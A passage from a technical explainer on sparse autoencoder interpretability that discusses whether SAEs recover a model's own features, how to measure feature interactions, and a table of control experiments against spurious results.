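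The post's example of colour and shape is another version of the product-or-third-feature problem. Sparsity can lead an SAE to learn "blue square" as one feature, as in the earlier example, but it can also favour separate features. Suppose there are nine colours and nine shapes, and three of each are present at once in every possible pairing. Separate features then need 3 + 3 = 6 active units, while features for pairs need 3 × 3 = 9, so a well-trained SAE would learn separate colours and shapes. In both cases, the number of active features determines what the SAE learns, and the model may use the other description.

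As a second example, suppose ten neurons together approximate $x^2$ and the next layer reads only the one weighted sum that gives the answer. The neurons' activations can vary in up to nine other directions that have no effect on the next layer. An SAE cannot distinguish the direction that matters from the others, and the features it finds may still seem meaningful because they all respond to $x$. Adding combination units would describe this unused variation in more detail.

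Commenters on the post raise reasonable objections. One is that we can test a feature by changing it and seeing whether the model's output changes. The authors agree that this gives some evidence, but note that changing a direction that is only close to the right one would also affect the output. Another commenter argues that a readable description is valuable even if the model divides things up differently, since "red square" and "red circle" together contain everything about red. The authors answer that the same argument would justify using individual neurons, which describe the activations without any error. In their view, the entire task is to work out the model's own features from what later layers do.

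For combinations, this disagreement matters less than it seems, because we can measure an interaction without knowing which features are the right ones. With four combined features, we can put each into the model in turn and calculate

$$I = g(\text{red square}) - g(\text{red circle}) - g(\text{blue square}) + g(\text{blue circle})$$

If the responses are 2, 1, 1 and 0, later layers treat colour and shape separately. If the responses are 1, 0, 0 and 0, later layers respond to the combination. We use the dictionary to choose what to test, and the model's responses to decide between these two cases. The test only works if we can vary colour and shape independently, through either the dictionary or the text.

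The post recommends using more information about the computation, such as weights, gradients or several layers at once. Transcoders are a step in this direction but don't solve the problem. As one commenter points out, if an MLP only rotates a curve, a transcoder will still cut the curve into separate features. The authors agree and accept that their argument isn't conclusive, which is why they put "may be" in the title.

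### Controls

Readable labels are weak evidence, because SAEs produce them even for models that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Gerasimov and colleagues also found high scores for SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Stability was more informative, since the share of stable features fell sharply in the random model.

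A good probing score may also depend little on what the SAE has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random values scored within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones when the probe could use five features.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends turning such comparisons into a statistical test. Researchers would apply the same method to many randomised versions of the model and count how often the result looks as good as the real model's. An untrained model will still show some interactions, because its neurons are non-linear too. Kutsyk and Hua's team cite a proof that an MLP with random weights can compute the AND of arbitrary features. The trained model should therefore have stronger or more consistent interactions than the random versions.

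Picking the best of many units can also produce an impressive result by chance. If 7,500 units have no real effect and their scores follow a bell curve, the highest score will typically be almost 4 standard deviations above the average. The simplest remedy is to choose the unit using one set of texts and test it on another.

The following controls address these faults. The entries describe star and coffee, but the same steps apply to any pair.

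| Control | How to apply it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A wider SAE with equal parameters | Spend the combination units' weights on ordinary features and train for equally long | A gain that comes only from having more weights or more training |
| Shuffled feature pairs | Give star and coffee random partners that fire with them equally often, then refit | Units that only record co-occurrence |
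| Several seeds | Retrain both layers and check that the same pair interacts with the same sign | Interactions that depend on one choice of directions |
| An untrained model | Repeat the whole analysis on models with random weights | Interactions and labels that any network of this design would produce |
| Held-out clamping tests | Fix new prompts and target words in advance, switch star and coffee on and off in all four combinations, then repeat with the unit held constant | Units that fit the activations but don't affect the output, and effects of a single feature |
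| Correction for picking the best of thousands | Test the chosen unit on new data, or divide the significance threshold by the number of units examined | A lucky unit |
| Ablation of the traced neurons | Remove the neurons that should combine star and coffee, and separately some equally active random ones. Only the first removal should shrink the interaction, and star and coffee should remain | Neurons that fire alongside the combination without producing it |
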